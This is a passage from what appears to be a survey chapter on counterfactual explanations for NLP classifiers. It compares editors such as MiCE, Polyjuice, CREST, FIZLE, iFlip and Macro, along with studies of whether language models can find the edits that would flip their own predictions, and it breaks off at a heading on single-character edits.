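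Betti, Abrate and colleagues (2023), in *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, report fewer changes and shorter running times than MiCE with a model half the size. Their editor, RELITC, also hides important words and puts the wanted label in front, but it fills the gaps one at a time. Ten gaps can be filled in 3.6 million different orders. RELITC starts with the gap whose candidate words $w$ have the lowest entropy,

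$$H_i = -\sum_w p_i(w) \log p_i(w)$$

which is where the model is most certain. A gap with two candidates at 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 and comes before one with two candidates at 0.5 each, which has 0.69. By the time RELITC reaches the uncertain gaps, there is more text around them to go by. It uses BERT, which puts exactly one token in each gap, so it gives up T5's freedom to change the length.

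### What the label and the gradient contribute

Ross and colleagues explained classifiers built on RoBERTa-large, using T5-base as the editor. Both models are small by current standards, so the results describe models of that time. The classifiers labelled IMDB film reviews, sorted newsgroup posts into six topics, and answered multiple-choice questions about passages from RACE, a collection of reading tests. For RACE, MiCE edits only the passage.

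| Editor | IMDB: flipped | IMDB: words changed | Newsgroups: flipped | Newsgroups: words changed | RACE: flipped | RACE: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 17.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 91.5% | 33.1% |
| MiCE trained with random gaps | 100% | 25.7% | 96.8% | 37.8% | 79.9% | 44.0% |
| T5 without further training | 99.5% | 36.0% | 94.1% | 41.8% | – | – |

Even without further training, T5 almost always flips the prediction on film reviews, because one of its many attempts is likely to succeed. Training mainly makes the edits smaller, since T5 then needs fewer gaps to flip the prediction. Choosing the gaps by gradient matters most on RACE, where training with random gaps lowers the flip rate by more than 11 points.

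Putting the label in front of the text has an even larger effect on the size of the edits. When Ross and colleagues left the label out of both training and editing, MiCE still flipped 99.4 percent of the film reviews but changed 36.9 percent of the words. Adding the label only in editing reduced this to 36.2 percent, adding it only in training reduced it to 32.7 percent, and adding it in both reduced it to 17.3 percent. This makes sense, since T5 can't use a label whose meaning it never learned. If it has learned the labels but isn't given one, it has to infer the verdict from the remaining words, which mostly support the original verdict.

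### A review that turns on its rating

One reviewer praises a film set in the Second World War for tying its storylines together, the depth of its characters and its "outstanding" acting, calls it fun and ends with "7/10". The classifier labels the review positive. When MiCE changes only the rating, to "4/10", the label becomes negative. The edit changes one word out of about 105, a distance of 0.01. A person would probably be puzzled by the new rating but would still call the text favourable.

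To check whether this was a fluke, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5 percent of a review's words. For each word $t$, they compared its share of removals, $p_r(t)$, with its share of the words in the reviews, $p(t)$. For example, if "7/10" made up 1 in 10,000 words but 1 in 100 removals, the ratio $p_r(t)/p(t)$ would be 100. They did the same for insertions.

In edits from positive to negative, the five words with the highest removal ratios were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". The words inserted at the highest rates included "1", "4", "awful" and "disappointed". In edits from negative to positive, "4/10" ranked first among the removals, ahead of "ridiculous" and "horrible". Ross and colleagues conclude that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. The ratios support only the weaker claim that ratings are unusually good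 places to make a small edit. Changing only the rating in every review that has one would show how often the rating alone decides the label. The classifier presumably learned to rely on ratings because they are good evidence of a reviewer's opinion.

In a second test, the researchers put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10 percent of the RACE training data, so that a model could learn to look for the phrase. The trained model scored 84 percent on the normal test, the same as the original model, so its accuracy didn't reveal this planted fault. But 17.2 percent of MiCE's edits contained the phrase. In one passage, all four of a man's children went to Peking University, and the model correctly answered "all". It switched to "three" after MiCE inserted "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks", although the passage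 still said that all of them went there.

A method that highlights or deletes words couldn't have found this, because the phrase wasn't in the passage. But T5 probably learned the phrase from the altered training texts, and an editor trained on other texts might never have produced it.

### How small the edits really are

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits to 76 film reviews with edits that people had made to reverse the reviews' true labels. They used only reviews for which the human edit had also flipped the classifier's prediction. People changed 14.9 percent of the words on average and MiCE changed 17.9 percent, but MiCE changed only about 30 percent of the words that people changed. Some difference is to be expected, since MiCE has to change only the classifier's output, not the true label. The small overlap also means that the same prediction often has several quite different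 explanations of about the same size.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits are not minimal in the strict sense, which would require that no smaller subset of an edit's changes also flips the prediction. SEDC's definition of an explanation includes this condition for deleted words. Checking it for a rewrite takes a lot of computation, because an edit with 40 separate changes has about a trillion subsets. A faster check, needing only 40 runs of the classifier, would undo the changes one at a time. If the prediction stays flipped without a change, that change was unnecessary. This check can miss a smaller edit that requires undoing several changes together.

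Another check doesn't require knowing the smallest edit. In *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) feed an editor its own output and use its earlier texts in place of the missing correct answer. Suppose an editor turns a positive review into a negative one by changing 10 words. Changing those words back would make the review positive again, so an editor that always found the smallest edit would need at most 10 changes to do this. If it makes 25, it missed a smaller edit.

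### Editors that don't consult the explained model

MiCE uses the explained model to choose the gaps and to test every candidate. An editor can also write its edits without any reference to that model. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained the language model GPT-2 to make many kinds of changes to a sentence, and users pick a kind with a *control code*. There are eight codes, which can change "A dog is embraced by the woman" as follows:

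| Control code | Edited sentence |
|---|---|
| negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle (swap phrases) | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| lexical (change one word) | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
| resemantic (replace a phrase) | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| delete | A dog is embraced. |
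| restructure (change the grammar) | A dog is hugging the woman. |

Wu and colleagues collected 186,451 pairs of similar sentences for training, mostly from existing datasets, and used a program to label each pair with the code that best described the difference. GPT-2 can only continue a text, so each training example starts with the whole original sentence, followed by the code, a copy of the sentence with gaps, and the words for the gaps. A user can supply the code and the gaps or leave either to Polyjuice. Given "It is ___ great for kids" and the code for negation, Polyjuice writes "not", whereas models trained without codes suggest "also" or "fun and".

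Polyjuice uses the explained model only after generating the edits, when a user runs them through it and selects some. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore describes the generation as detached from the model and connected to it only by the filtering. The advantage is that Polyjuice also yields edits that should change the output but don't. If "It is great for kids" becomes "It is scary for kids" and the label stays positive, something is wrong with the classifier. MiCE would discard this edit as a failure because the label didn't change.

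Wu and colleagues looked for edits with surprising effects on a model that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. The model was 98.2 percent confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. Changing "friend" to "woman" in the second question flipped the prediction, although SHAP had given "friend" little weight. Changing "help" to "find" did not flip it, even though finding a depressed friend is different from helping one.

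Thirteen graduate students who knew about model explanations studied this model. For each example, they saw the SHAP weights, wrote about six edits of their own and saw how the model responded. They then predicted its output for new edits. On Polyjuice edits selected because they contradicted the SHAP weights, they were wrong 45 percent of the time, close to the error rate for guessing. This is weak evidence about Polyjuice edits in general, because the selection favours edits that would mislead anyone who trusts the weights. It still suggests that the students had missed something about the model, even after testing it themselves. Most of their own edits had changed the words with the highest weights.

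Control codes also let a user test one kind of change on many sentences. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Wu and colleagues negated sentences in pairs that a model had correctly labelled neutral. The label changed to contradiction about 43 percent of the time when they used "not" or "n't", and 92.8 percent of the time when they replaced a word such as "the" or "this" with "no". Some of the new labels are correct, but many aren't. For example, "A woman is holding a baby by a window" doesn't tell us whether she is looking out of it, so "This woman is not looking out the window" should still be neutral.

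Polyjuice is less reliable for explaining a particular prediction, because nothing steers it towards flipping that prediction. None of its codes turns a post about baseball into one about religion, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the codes are not exhaustive. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice has to learn from existing pairs of originals and counterfactuals, which many classification tasks lack. The true labels of its edits are also unknown, so people who want to use them as training data still have to label them, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out.

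### Edits that could pass for real texts

An editor can also learn the explained model's behaviour from its outputs alone, without its gradients. Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021) do this with CounterfactualGAN in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*. They call a counterfactual realistic if it is indistinguishable from the other texts in the dataset, so a realistic tweet may contain errors that would look odd in a news report. "I loved how the police helped me solve my case" could realistically become "I loved how the police helped me solve nothing", but not "how the police helped me solve my".

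CounterfactualGAN turns a text $x$ into embeddings, changes them to suit the target $y'$ and turns the result back into words:

$$\tilde{x} = \text{Dec}(G(\text{Enc}(x), y'))$$

Enc is a small version of BERT, Dec converts embeddings to words, and $G$, the generator, makes the change. $G$ learns from the feedback of a second network, the discriminator, which predicts whether embeddings come from a real text or from $G$, and which label the explained model would give them. The discriminator learns these labels from the explained model's outputs, not from the true labels, so the edits reflect the model's mistakes too. To keep $G$ from changing more than necessary, a further penalty applies if a second pass, back to the original label, does not restore the original text.

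On short film-review sentences, CounterfactualGAN's edits usually reached a randomly assigned target. Their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.80 and 0.90 for three explained models, while the best of four word-level methods scored between 0.65 and 0.70. On natural language inference, the scores were only 0.46 to 0.53, and for one model a word-level method did better. After 17 minutes of training, CounterfactualGAN edited all 1,331 test sentences in about 8 seconds, because it needs no search. It doesn't seem to cope with long texts. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, couldn't train it successfully on full IMDB reviews despite many attempts.

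In a survey, 196 native English speakers judged CounterfactualGAN's edits more natural in 51 to 84 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the rival method. Robeer and colleagues also count it as a success that these edits differed more in meaning from the originals than the other methods' edits did, because readers have to notice a difference to learn from it. This conflicts with the usual preference for minimal edits. The argument is strong against misspellings and near-synonyms, but much weaker against a clear one-word change, such as "7/10" to "4/10".

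### Trading closeness for freedom

Another reason to question minimality, according to Treviso and colleagues, is that searching for the smallest edit can make the text worse. Their editor, CREST, also uses T5 to fill gaps for a given label, but it finds the gaps with a *rationalizer*, a classifier that selects a limited share of the words and then predicts the label from those words alone. CREST hides the selected words. The user sets the share in advance, so no binary search is necessary. The gaps are the words the rationalizer itself relies on, so the edits explain a different classifier only to the extent that it relies on the same words.

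These are some of the results on IMDB:

| Editor | Target label reached | Edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4% | 0.14 | 73 |
| MiCE with binary search | 72.1% | 0.20 | 77 |
| MiCE, 50% hidden | 83.2% | 0.65 | 90 |
| CREST, 30% hidden | 75.8% | 0.33 | 67 |
| CREST, 50% hidden | 93.2% | 0.66 | 51 |

MiCE's 72.1 percent is compatible with the 100 percent that Ross and colleagues reported. They counted how often the edits changed the explained model's prediction, while Treviso and colleagues used a smaller T5 and checked the edits with a separate RoBERTa classifier. Using a separate classifier makes sense for training data, which is CREST's other purpose, but not for explanations.

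Editors that rewrite more text reach the target label more often, but people reach it most often and with the smallest changes. On natural language inference, where the texts are shorter, CREST with 30 percent of the text hidden nearly matched MiCE's success rate (75.5 against 76.2 percent) with a smaller edit distance (0.29 against 0.35), so an editor can sometimes skip MiCE's search and still stay close to the original text.

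Human raters also preferred CREST to MiCE. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave CREST's film reviews 4.06 for expressing the target label and 3.44 for naturalness. MiCE got 2.76 and 2.29, and human edits got 4.60 and 4.36. But only two people rated the reviews, and CREST and MiCE had both hidden half of the text, which is far more than MiCE normally changes.

CREST's texts have a lower perplexity (51) than the original reviews (67), but the raters found them less natural than human edits. One review praises a scene where physicists play badminton and wait for someone "to retrieve the birdie". In CREST's version, the reviewer watched "the zombies" and thought they were waiting for someone "to retrieve the junkie".

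### What a larger edit gains and loses

In one RACE passage, a man called Mark flies in George's small plane once, is frightened, and thanks George for "those two trips". George is surprised, and Mark explains that he means his first and his last. When asked how often Mark went up in the plane, the model wrongly answered "twice". MiCE replaced "two trips" with "tricks" in both Mark's thanks and George's surprised reply, and rewrote the line about the first and last trip. The model then answered "only once". If the editor had changed only Mark's thanks, George would have been asking about two trips that nobody had mentioned.

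The edit gives a developer a good hypothesis, that the model interpreted Mark's joke literally. But it doesn't show which line caused the error. The answer may have come from the number in "two trips" or from counting a first and a last trip, and MiCE changed both lines.

A one-word edit shows which change flipped the prediction, but this becomes harder to tell as edits grow. MiCE moved a post about the history of Shea Stadium from the recreation topic to "alt" by repeatedly replacing the Giants, a football team, with "Atheists". It also replaced Yankee Stadium with "MetLife Stadium" and the year 1958 with 1977. The repeated "Atheists" suggests that the classifier associates "alt" with atheism, but perhaps a single mention would have been enough. Changing the year probably had no effect. T5 fills each gap with words that suit the label and the sentence, whether or not they are needed to flip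 the prediction.

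## Prompting a large language model to write the edit

A developer can use a large language model as the editor and describe the wanted edit in a prompt, which avoids the training that MiCE needs for each task.

Researchers prompt a large language model to edit a text for one of two purposes. The edit can explain another model, usually a small classifier, or it can explain the language model's own answer, in which case it is called a *self-generated counterfactual*. In the first case, someone has to run the classifier to find out how a change affects its output. In the second, one might hope that the language model can better predict the effect of a change, because it also gave the answer.

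### One prompt or two

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIZLE, which needs no training or example edits. Its one-step version uses a single prompt containing the task, the text, the classifier's label, the wanted label, and an instruction to make minimal changes to the text that turn the first label into the second.

The two-step version first prompts the model to list the words that caused the label, then prompts it to change as few of those words as possible. For "I loved the movie", the list would probably contain "loved", and the edit might be "I hated the movie".

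MiCE also picks out important words first, but it finds them with the explained model's gradient. FIZLE's language model gets only the label, so its list is a guess about which words would matter to a classifier. The classifier isn't run on the edit until the edit is finished.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues explained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on film reviews, news items with four topics, and sentence pairs for natural language inference. These are the results for two of their editors, with edit distance divided by the length of the longer text:

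| Editor and prompt | Films: flipped | Films: distance | News: flipped | News: distance | Pairs: flipped | Pairs: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one step | 99.6% | 0.23 | 84.4% | 0.28 | 78.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4, two steps | 97.2% | 0.14 | 82.4% | 0.23 | 73.6% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, one step | 99.6% | 0.56 | 90.1% | 0.55 | 79.4% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, two steps | 93.6% | 0.39 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 66.6% | 0.09 |

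The word list restricts the editor, so with two steps both models usually change less of the text and flip fewer predictions. On news, GPT-4o's flip rate drops by almost 28 percentage points. Weaker models don't follow the same pattern. GPT-3.5 flipped 78.5 percent of film reviews with two steps and 59.2 percent with one, perhaps because it needed the extra guidance. McAleese and Keane later compared FIZLE with older editors.

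These scores cover only texts that DistilBERT had labelled correctly, and the prompt includes this fact. On such texts the classifier's label matches a competent reader's, so a guess based on ordinary reading will often be right. Such a guess is much less reliable when the classifier is wrong, which is when developers most need explanations.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the editing models had little information about DistilBERT's weak points. The researchers instructed them to make each text harder to classify without changing its true label. DistilBERT correctly labelled 93.4 percent of the original film reviews and 95.4 percent of the versions edited by GPT-4o.

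### Sending failed drafts back

iFlip, the editor that Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, propose, runs the classifier on every draft. If the draft gets the wanted label, iFlip returns it and stops. Otherwise it sends the draft back to the language model for up to five refinements:

$$\tilde{x}_k = G(x, \tilde{x}_{k-1}, y, \tilde{y}, f_k)$$

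Here $G$ is the language model, $x$ the original text, $\tilde{x}_{k-1}$ the last draft, $y$ the original label and $\tilde{y}$ the wanted one. The feedback $f_k$ can take three forms:

- The first is confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the label it currently predicts.
- Feature attribution is a list of the words that contributed most to the prediction, according to SHAP, LIME or one of two other methods.
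- With natural language feedback, the language model comments on its own draft in writing and then revises the draft in the light of the comment.

A fourth variant combines confidence, SHAP and the written comments.

Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with one-step FIZLE and two other prompting methods. CGG gives the language model the most important quarter of the words and a few example edits. Causal What-Ifs has the model revise its edit repeatedly without any of these feedback signals, even after an edit succeeds. The results below use Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and BERT as the explained model. For the sentence pairs, the editor changed the first sentence, the premise. Similarity is again the cosine similarity between embeddings.

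| Editor | Films: flipped | Films: similarity | News: flipped | News: similarity | Premises: flipped | Premises: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one step | 92.4% | 0.87 | 41.6% | 0.71 | 40.2% | 0.90 |
| CGG | 88.7% | 0.87 | 52.6% | 0.69 | 30.7% | 0.85 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 0.79 | 63.6% | 0.46 | 37.2% | 0.82 |
| iFlip, written comments | 99.6% | 0.90 | 90.0% | 0.53 | 56.6% | 0.82 |
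| iFlip, combined feedback | 100% | 0.90 | 97.5% | 0.46 | 59.2% | 0.86 |

Averaged over all models and datasets, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8 percent higher than the other methods' in relative terms, and its similarity was 4.95 percent lower. The gap in similarity was much larger on news, where FIZLE scored 0.71 and iFlip scored 0.53 or less.

### What the feedback contributes

Most of the gain seems to come from repeated attempts. When Wang and colleagues removed the feedback and had a smaller editor, OLMo2-7B, write a new draft after each failure, it flipped 74.2 percent of news items, compared with 30.8 percent for FIZLE with the same language model. With written comments, the editor flipped 73.5 percent, slightly less than without feedback. With a list of randomly chosen "important" words, it flipped 79.4 percent. On premises, written comments raised the rate from 50.8 to 63.8 percent,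 but random words raised it further, to 67.2 percent.

Using the real importance scores to point the editor to the most important words, rather than the least important ones, raised the flip rate by about 1 percent and reduced the amount of editing by 11 percent. These gains are modest, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the language models often rewrite whole sentences instead of changing only the listed words.

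iFlip's first prompt also differs from FIZLE's, and includes a hint about the task. With OLMo2-7B, iFlip needed only 0.13 refinements per film review on average. So the great majority of its successes were first drafts, and it flipped 96 to 99 percent of the reviews where FIZLE flipped 58.5 percent. Refinement can't explain much of that difference.

Without the rule of stopping at the first success, the flip rate on news with written comments fell from 73.5 to 54.8 percent, because the language model went on to spoil edits that already worked. In one sentence pair, BERT initially labeled "A man making designs in the dirt outside" as neutral with respect to the premise. The second draft replaced this with a man cleaning a spotless carpet indoors, and BERT's label changed to contradiction, as intended. The third draft kept the carpet but moved the man back outside, and the label returned to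 neutral.

Keeping the best successful draft would presumably also have prevented the damage. A drawback of the rule is that iFlip never searches for a smaller version of a successful edit, as MiCE does with its binary search.

### Edits that satisfy readers

A news item about Gold Fields, a mining company, reports that it won an appeal in its fight against a hostile takeover. BERT labels the item business, and iFlip had to edit the text so that BERT would label it world news. The first draft mentioned a "global appeal" and concerns at the United Nations, but BERT still predicted business. The label changed with the second draft, which dropped the takeover bid and described a worldwide discussion about mining and international stability.

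Wang and colleagues consider the second draft more complete and realistic, but it is a weak explanation. BERT labels a text about global stability as world news, as any reader would expect, and the edit doesn't show which part of the original item led BERT to label it business.

In the iFlip user study, three people rated edits of ten news items on six-point scales. iFlip with written comments scored 5.10 for completeness, compared with 3.27 for FIZLE and 2.83 for CGG, and 5.13 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.93 and 2.67. The raters had instructions to judge completeness by whether the edited text supports the new label, a criterion that favors edits like iFlip's. One example in the guidelines changes "this quarter" to "this sports quarter" in a sentence about company profits, which moves the prediction from business to sports. The guidelines recommend a score of 1 or 2 for this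 edit. But a developer would want to see it, because it shows that one misplaced word can outweigh the topic of the sentence in the model's prediction.

Some of iFlip's failures are also more informative than its successes. In one example, the premise describes a girl pushing a scooter over grass, and the hypothesis is "The girl is outside". The editor moved the girl indoors, which should have produced a contradiction, but BERT predicted neutral. Two drafts later, with the girl riding the scooter indoors, BERT predicted that the premise entailed she was outside. The edits were correct each time, and the errors were BERT's.

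A low flip rate can be due to the classifier. Wang and colleagues ran the same FIZLE edits, written by Llama 3.3 70B, through a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier. The edits flipped 40.2 percent of BERT's predictions on premises and 75.9 percent of RoBERTa's.

### Explaining one's own answer on records with a known boundary

When a model explains itself, researchers can check how well its explanations match its behaviour. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tests this in a setting where the smallest successful edit is known. The inputs were records with two or four fields, such as a person's age and level of education, which a fixed template turned into a few lines of text.

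The income dataset contains every combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, 1,920 records in all. The model had to decide whether each person earned more than $50,000. A second dataset describes houses by floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and a third describes patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers first collected a model's prediction for every possible record, which gave them a complete map of its *decision boundary*, the line between records that get one answer and records that get the other.

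They then instructed the model to revise each record so that its own answer would change, and looked up the revised record on the map. One version of the prompt put no limit on the size of the change. The other required the smallest change that would work and explained how to measure it:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

This is Gower's distance, the average change per field as a share of the field's range. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79, so raising a person's age from 30 to 38 without changing their education gives (8/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.05.

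The table shows averages over seven models, among them o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7:

| Records | Flipped, any size | Flipped, smallest change required | Smallest change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 14% |

On the income records, the exact averages were 97.14 percent without a size limit and 36.30 percent when the change had to be minimal. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest successful change 14.9 percent of the time when the prompt required it. No model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset. More capable models and models that reason at length before answering weren't reliably better. The seven models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

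Unlimited edits mostly worked because they were extreme. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 changed it in 46 percent of cases to the largest house in the dataset, which has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The owner of a small house learns little from this about what makes the model predict a high price.

### Why asking for a small edit makes failure likelier

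Suppose a model's answer is "above $50,000" for people with a certain education who are at least 38, and the record gives an age of 30. If the model only has to change its answer, it can write 60 and succeed, even if its estimate of its own threshold is poor. To make the smallest change, it has to write exactly 38, because 37 doesn't change the answer and 39 is a year more than necessary.

Uncertainty about the boundary thus produces the trade-off between validity and minimality. If the model's guesses fell evenly on both sides of its threshold, about half the edits would succeed. The average success rates of 20 to 36 percent are lower, so the models tended to make changes that were too small. The instruction probably influenced them, since it mentions smallness but not how large a change is enough.

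This problem is smaller for an editor that can test its drafts. A program could try 31, 32, 33 and so on until the answer changed, whereas the self-explaining models had to commit to one edit without testing it.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Kalyvas and colleagues provide evidence on whether the collapse carries over to free text. They tested self-generated counterfactuals on film reviews and sentence pairs, with ten Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The model classifies a text, edits it to change the classification, and then classifies the edited text in a fresh conversation. They call the flip rate *faithfulness*, since a faithful edit changes the model's behaviour as intended.

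All the prompts required minimal changes, but the larger models still succeeded most of the time, so the steep fall seen on records doesn't reappear here. With the basic prompt, the largest Llama model flipped 82.4 percent of its predictions on film reviews, and the largest Qwen model flipped 94.0 percent.

A likely reason is that reviews are easier to change. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review well past the decision boundary in one step, whereas changing an age or floor area requires finding the right value on a scale. The edits may still be far larger than necessary. The study measures how much of the original text they preserve, not how far they overshoot the boundary. The experiment on records can't settle this either, although its researchers expect inputs with more dimensions to be harder.

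Averaged over the prompts, the smallest Llama model flipped 4.2 percent of its predictions on film reviews, and the largest flipped 89.3 percent. Across both tasks, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Kalyvas and colleagues also varied the second stage. The basic prompt attributes the label to an unnamed classifier, so the model may not identify the label as its own. In the chat-history variant, the model writes the edit in the same conversation as its answer. The rationale-guided variant uses FIZLE's two steps. The flip rate, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, was 62 percent for the basic prompt, 65 percent for chat history and 63 percent for the rationale-guided prompt.

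The paper concludes that the rationale-guided prompt lowers faithfulness. This is true compared with chat history, but compared with the basic prompt, faithfulness drops mostly in the larger Qwen models. On film reviews, it fell from 94.0 to 82.9 percent for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose from 82.4 to 89.4 percent for the largest Llama model.

### Overlap with human evidence

People had marked the passages in these texts that support the correct label. Kalyvas and colleagues used the markings to measure how many of a model's changes fall on human evidence:

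$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of changes inside the passages that people marked and $FP$ is the number outside, so an edit with three changes inside and two outside scores 0.6. On film reviews, the average score rose from 0.30 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.59 for the largest. Even the best models made a large share of their changes outside the marked passages.

The rationale-guided prompt gave the highest overlap in 15 of the 20 combinations and the smallest edits in 15, but its flip rate was usually not the highest. Listing the important words apparently steers the model towards words that people find important, whether or not its own answer depends on them.

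High overlap suggests a good explanation only if the model relies on the same words as people do. If a model relied on the "7/10" at the end of a review and the annotators had marked only the praise, an edit that changed the rating would score 0 even though it would be the best explanation of the prediction.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor editing

A self-explanation can fail because the model cannot identify what would change its answer, or because it identifies the change but writes the edit badly. The model may also write a good edit and then misread it, as BERT misread the example of the girl with the scooter.

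When the input is a record, bad writing is unlikely to cause the failures, since the model only has to fill in a few values. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested Llama 3.3 70B with 50 rewordings of the income question, and 91.4 percent of the failed edits failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary can't explain most failures. The paper also tested whether models could pick the closest of four records by Gower's distance. The reasoning models did so in 98 to 100 percent of cases, and the others in 58 to 72 percent. Difficulty with the measure may therefore have contributed to the non-reasoning models' failures, but not to those of o3.

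The remaining factor is *self-prediction*, a model's ability to tell what it would answer to a different input. The researchers found no attempt at it in 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general, as though someone else would judge the revised record. So it had partly misunderstood the task, which is different from lacking self-knowledge. But a prompt that had it explicitly predict its own answers to at least five candidates raised the flip rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the predictions were often wrong.

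*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* offers a plausible explanation for this. Training rewards models for predicting text and giving good answers, but not for predicting their own answers in another conversation.

Results on film reviews are harder to interpret as evidence for or against self-knowledge. Small models may fail because they can't follow the instructions or because they copy the text, and large models may succeed without self-knowledge. With FIZLE's one-step prompt, GPT-4 flipped 99.6 percent of DistilBERT's predictions with no information about DistilBERT beyond the label. An editor that has learned how people praise and criticise films can do well at flipping the predictions of almost any sentiment classifier, including its own.

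A better test would run each model's edits through other models of similar accuracy. If the edits flipped those models' predictions just as often, the model that wrote them would have shown a good understanding of sentiment but no special insight into itself. Researchers could also ask the model to predict how it will classify the edited text before it does so. A wrong prediction would point to poor self-knowledge. If the model correctly predicted that its edit would fail, it would have known its own behaviour but been unable to write a better edit.

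### Training a model on its own edits

Training can reward a model for finding the boundary, which prompting alone doesn't do. *Macro* samples several counterfactuals from a model, gives each a three-part score by running the same model on it, and trains the model to prefer the best to the worst.

The flip score $R_{\text{flip}}$ is 1 if the edit $\tilde{x}$ gets the wanted label $\hat{y}$, and 0 otherwise. The second part uses the *logits* $z$, the raw scores that the model gives each label before turning them into probabilities:

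$$R_{\text{aug}} = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(z_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}) - z_y(\tilde{x})\big) & \text{if the edit succeeds} \\ \sigma\big(z_y(x) - z_y(\tilde{x})\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A successful edit scores higher the further the wanted label is ahead of the original label $y$. A failed edit scores higher for lowering the original label's logit, because this brings it closer to success. The third part, $R_{\text{edit}} = 1 - \text{Lev}(x, \tilde{x})/|x|$, is higher for smaller edits and becomes negative when the number of changes exceeds the length of the text.

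The total is a weighted sum. Take three invented candidates and equal weights:

| Candidate | Flip | Logit part | Edit part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flips with a lead of 2, changes 20% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| B: flips with a lead of 4, changes 90% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| C: fails, lowers the old logit by 1, changes 10% | 0 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.63 |

A becomes the preferred edit $y_w$ and C the rejected one $y_l$. If C were missing, B would be the rejected edit, and the pair would teach the model to change less. If the candidates include an unchanged copy of the original, that copy is always the rejected edit. Texts for which no candidate changes the prediction are left out, so the model never trains on the cases where it failed completely.

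Macro trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an edit, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before training. The loss falls as the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred edit grows relative to the same ratio for the rejected edit. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the copy.

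The experiments covered four Qwen and Gemma models and seven languages: English, German, Chinese, Arabic, Swahili, Vietnamese and Russian. The models classified general sentences and Bible verses by topic. Compared with a prompt that guides the model to identify and replace important words, Macro raised the flip rate by 12.55 percent and the similarity to the original by 3.13 percent, both relative increases. Training on the preferred edits alone gave a similar flip rate but larger changes, so including the rejected edits in training evidently helps keep the changes small.

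The three parts of the score have different effects. Removing the flip score lowered the flip rate of Qwen3-8B by almost 12 points. The flip rate rose without the edit score, but the edits differed much more from the original texts.

*Macro* attributes the trade-off on records to prompts that don't limit the size of the edit, and considers it largely mitigated. The results support a weaker claim, because *Macro* compares edits with the original text, not with the smallest successful edit. A model could improve on both measures and still make edits much larger than it needs to cross its decision boundary. The flip rate also counts a change to any other label as a success, and with six or seven topics there are five or six such labels. For Qwen3-8B on general sentences, the flip rate rose from 61 to 70 percent while similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.70.

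The training also changes the model the edits explain. Its accuracy on the original tasks held up, but individual predictions may have changed, so the edits may not explain the model a developer started with.

English was not consistently the best language for these edits. After training, Gemma3-12B flipped 92 percent of its predictions on general sentences in Chinese and Arabic, and 84 percent in English. Writing the edit in English and then translating it flipped more predictions than Macro did, but the translation often changed more text than the original contained. Macro reduced two common errors. Copying the input unchanged fell by 58 percent, and answering in the wrong language fell by 50 percent. Swahili remained difficult for the Qwen models. Qwen3-8B's flip rate on Bible verses rose only from 11 to 27 percent, and Qwen3-4B's on general sentences fell from 49 to 41 percent.

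## Changing single characters

The smallest edit to a text changes one character. This usually produces a misspelling that people read without trouble, but it can flip a model's prediction.

### What a typo does to the input

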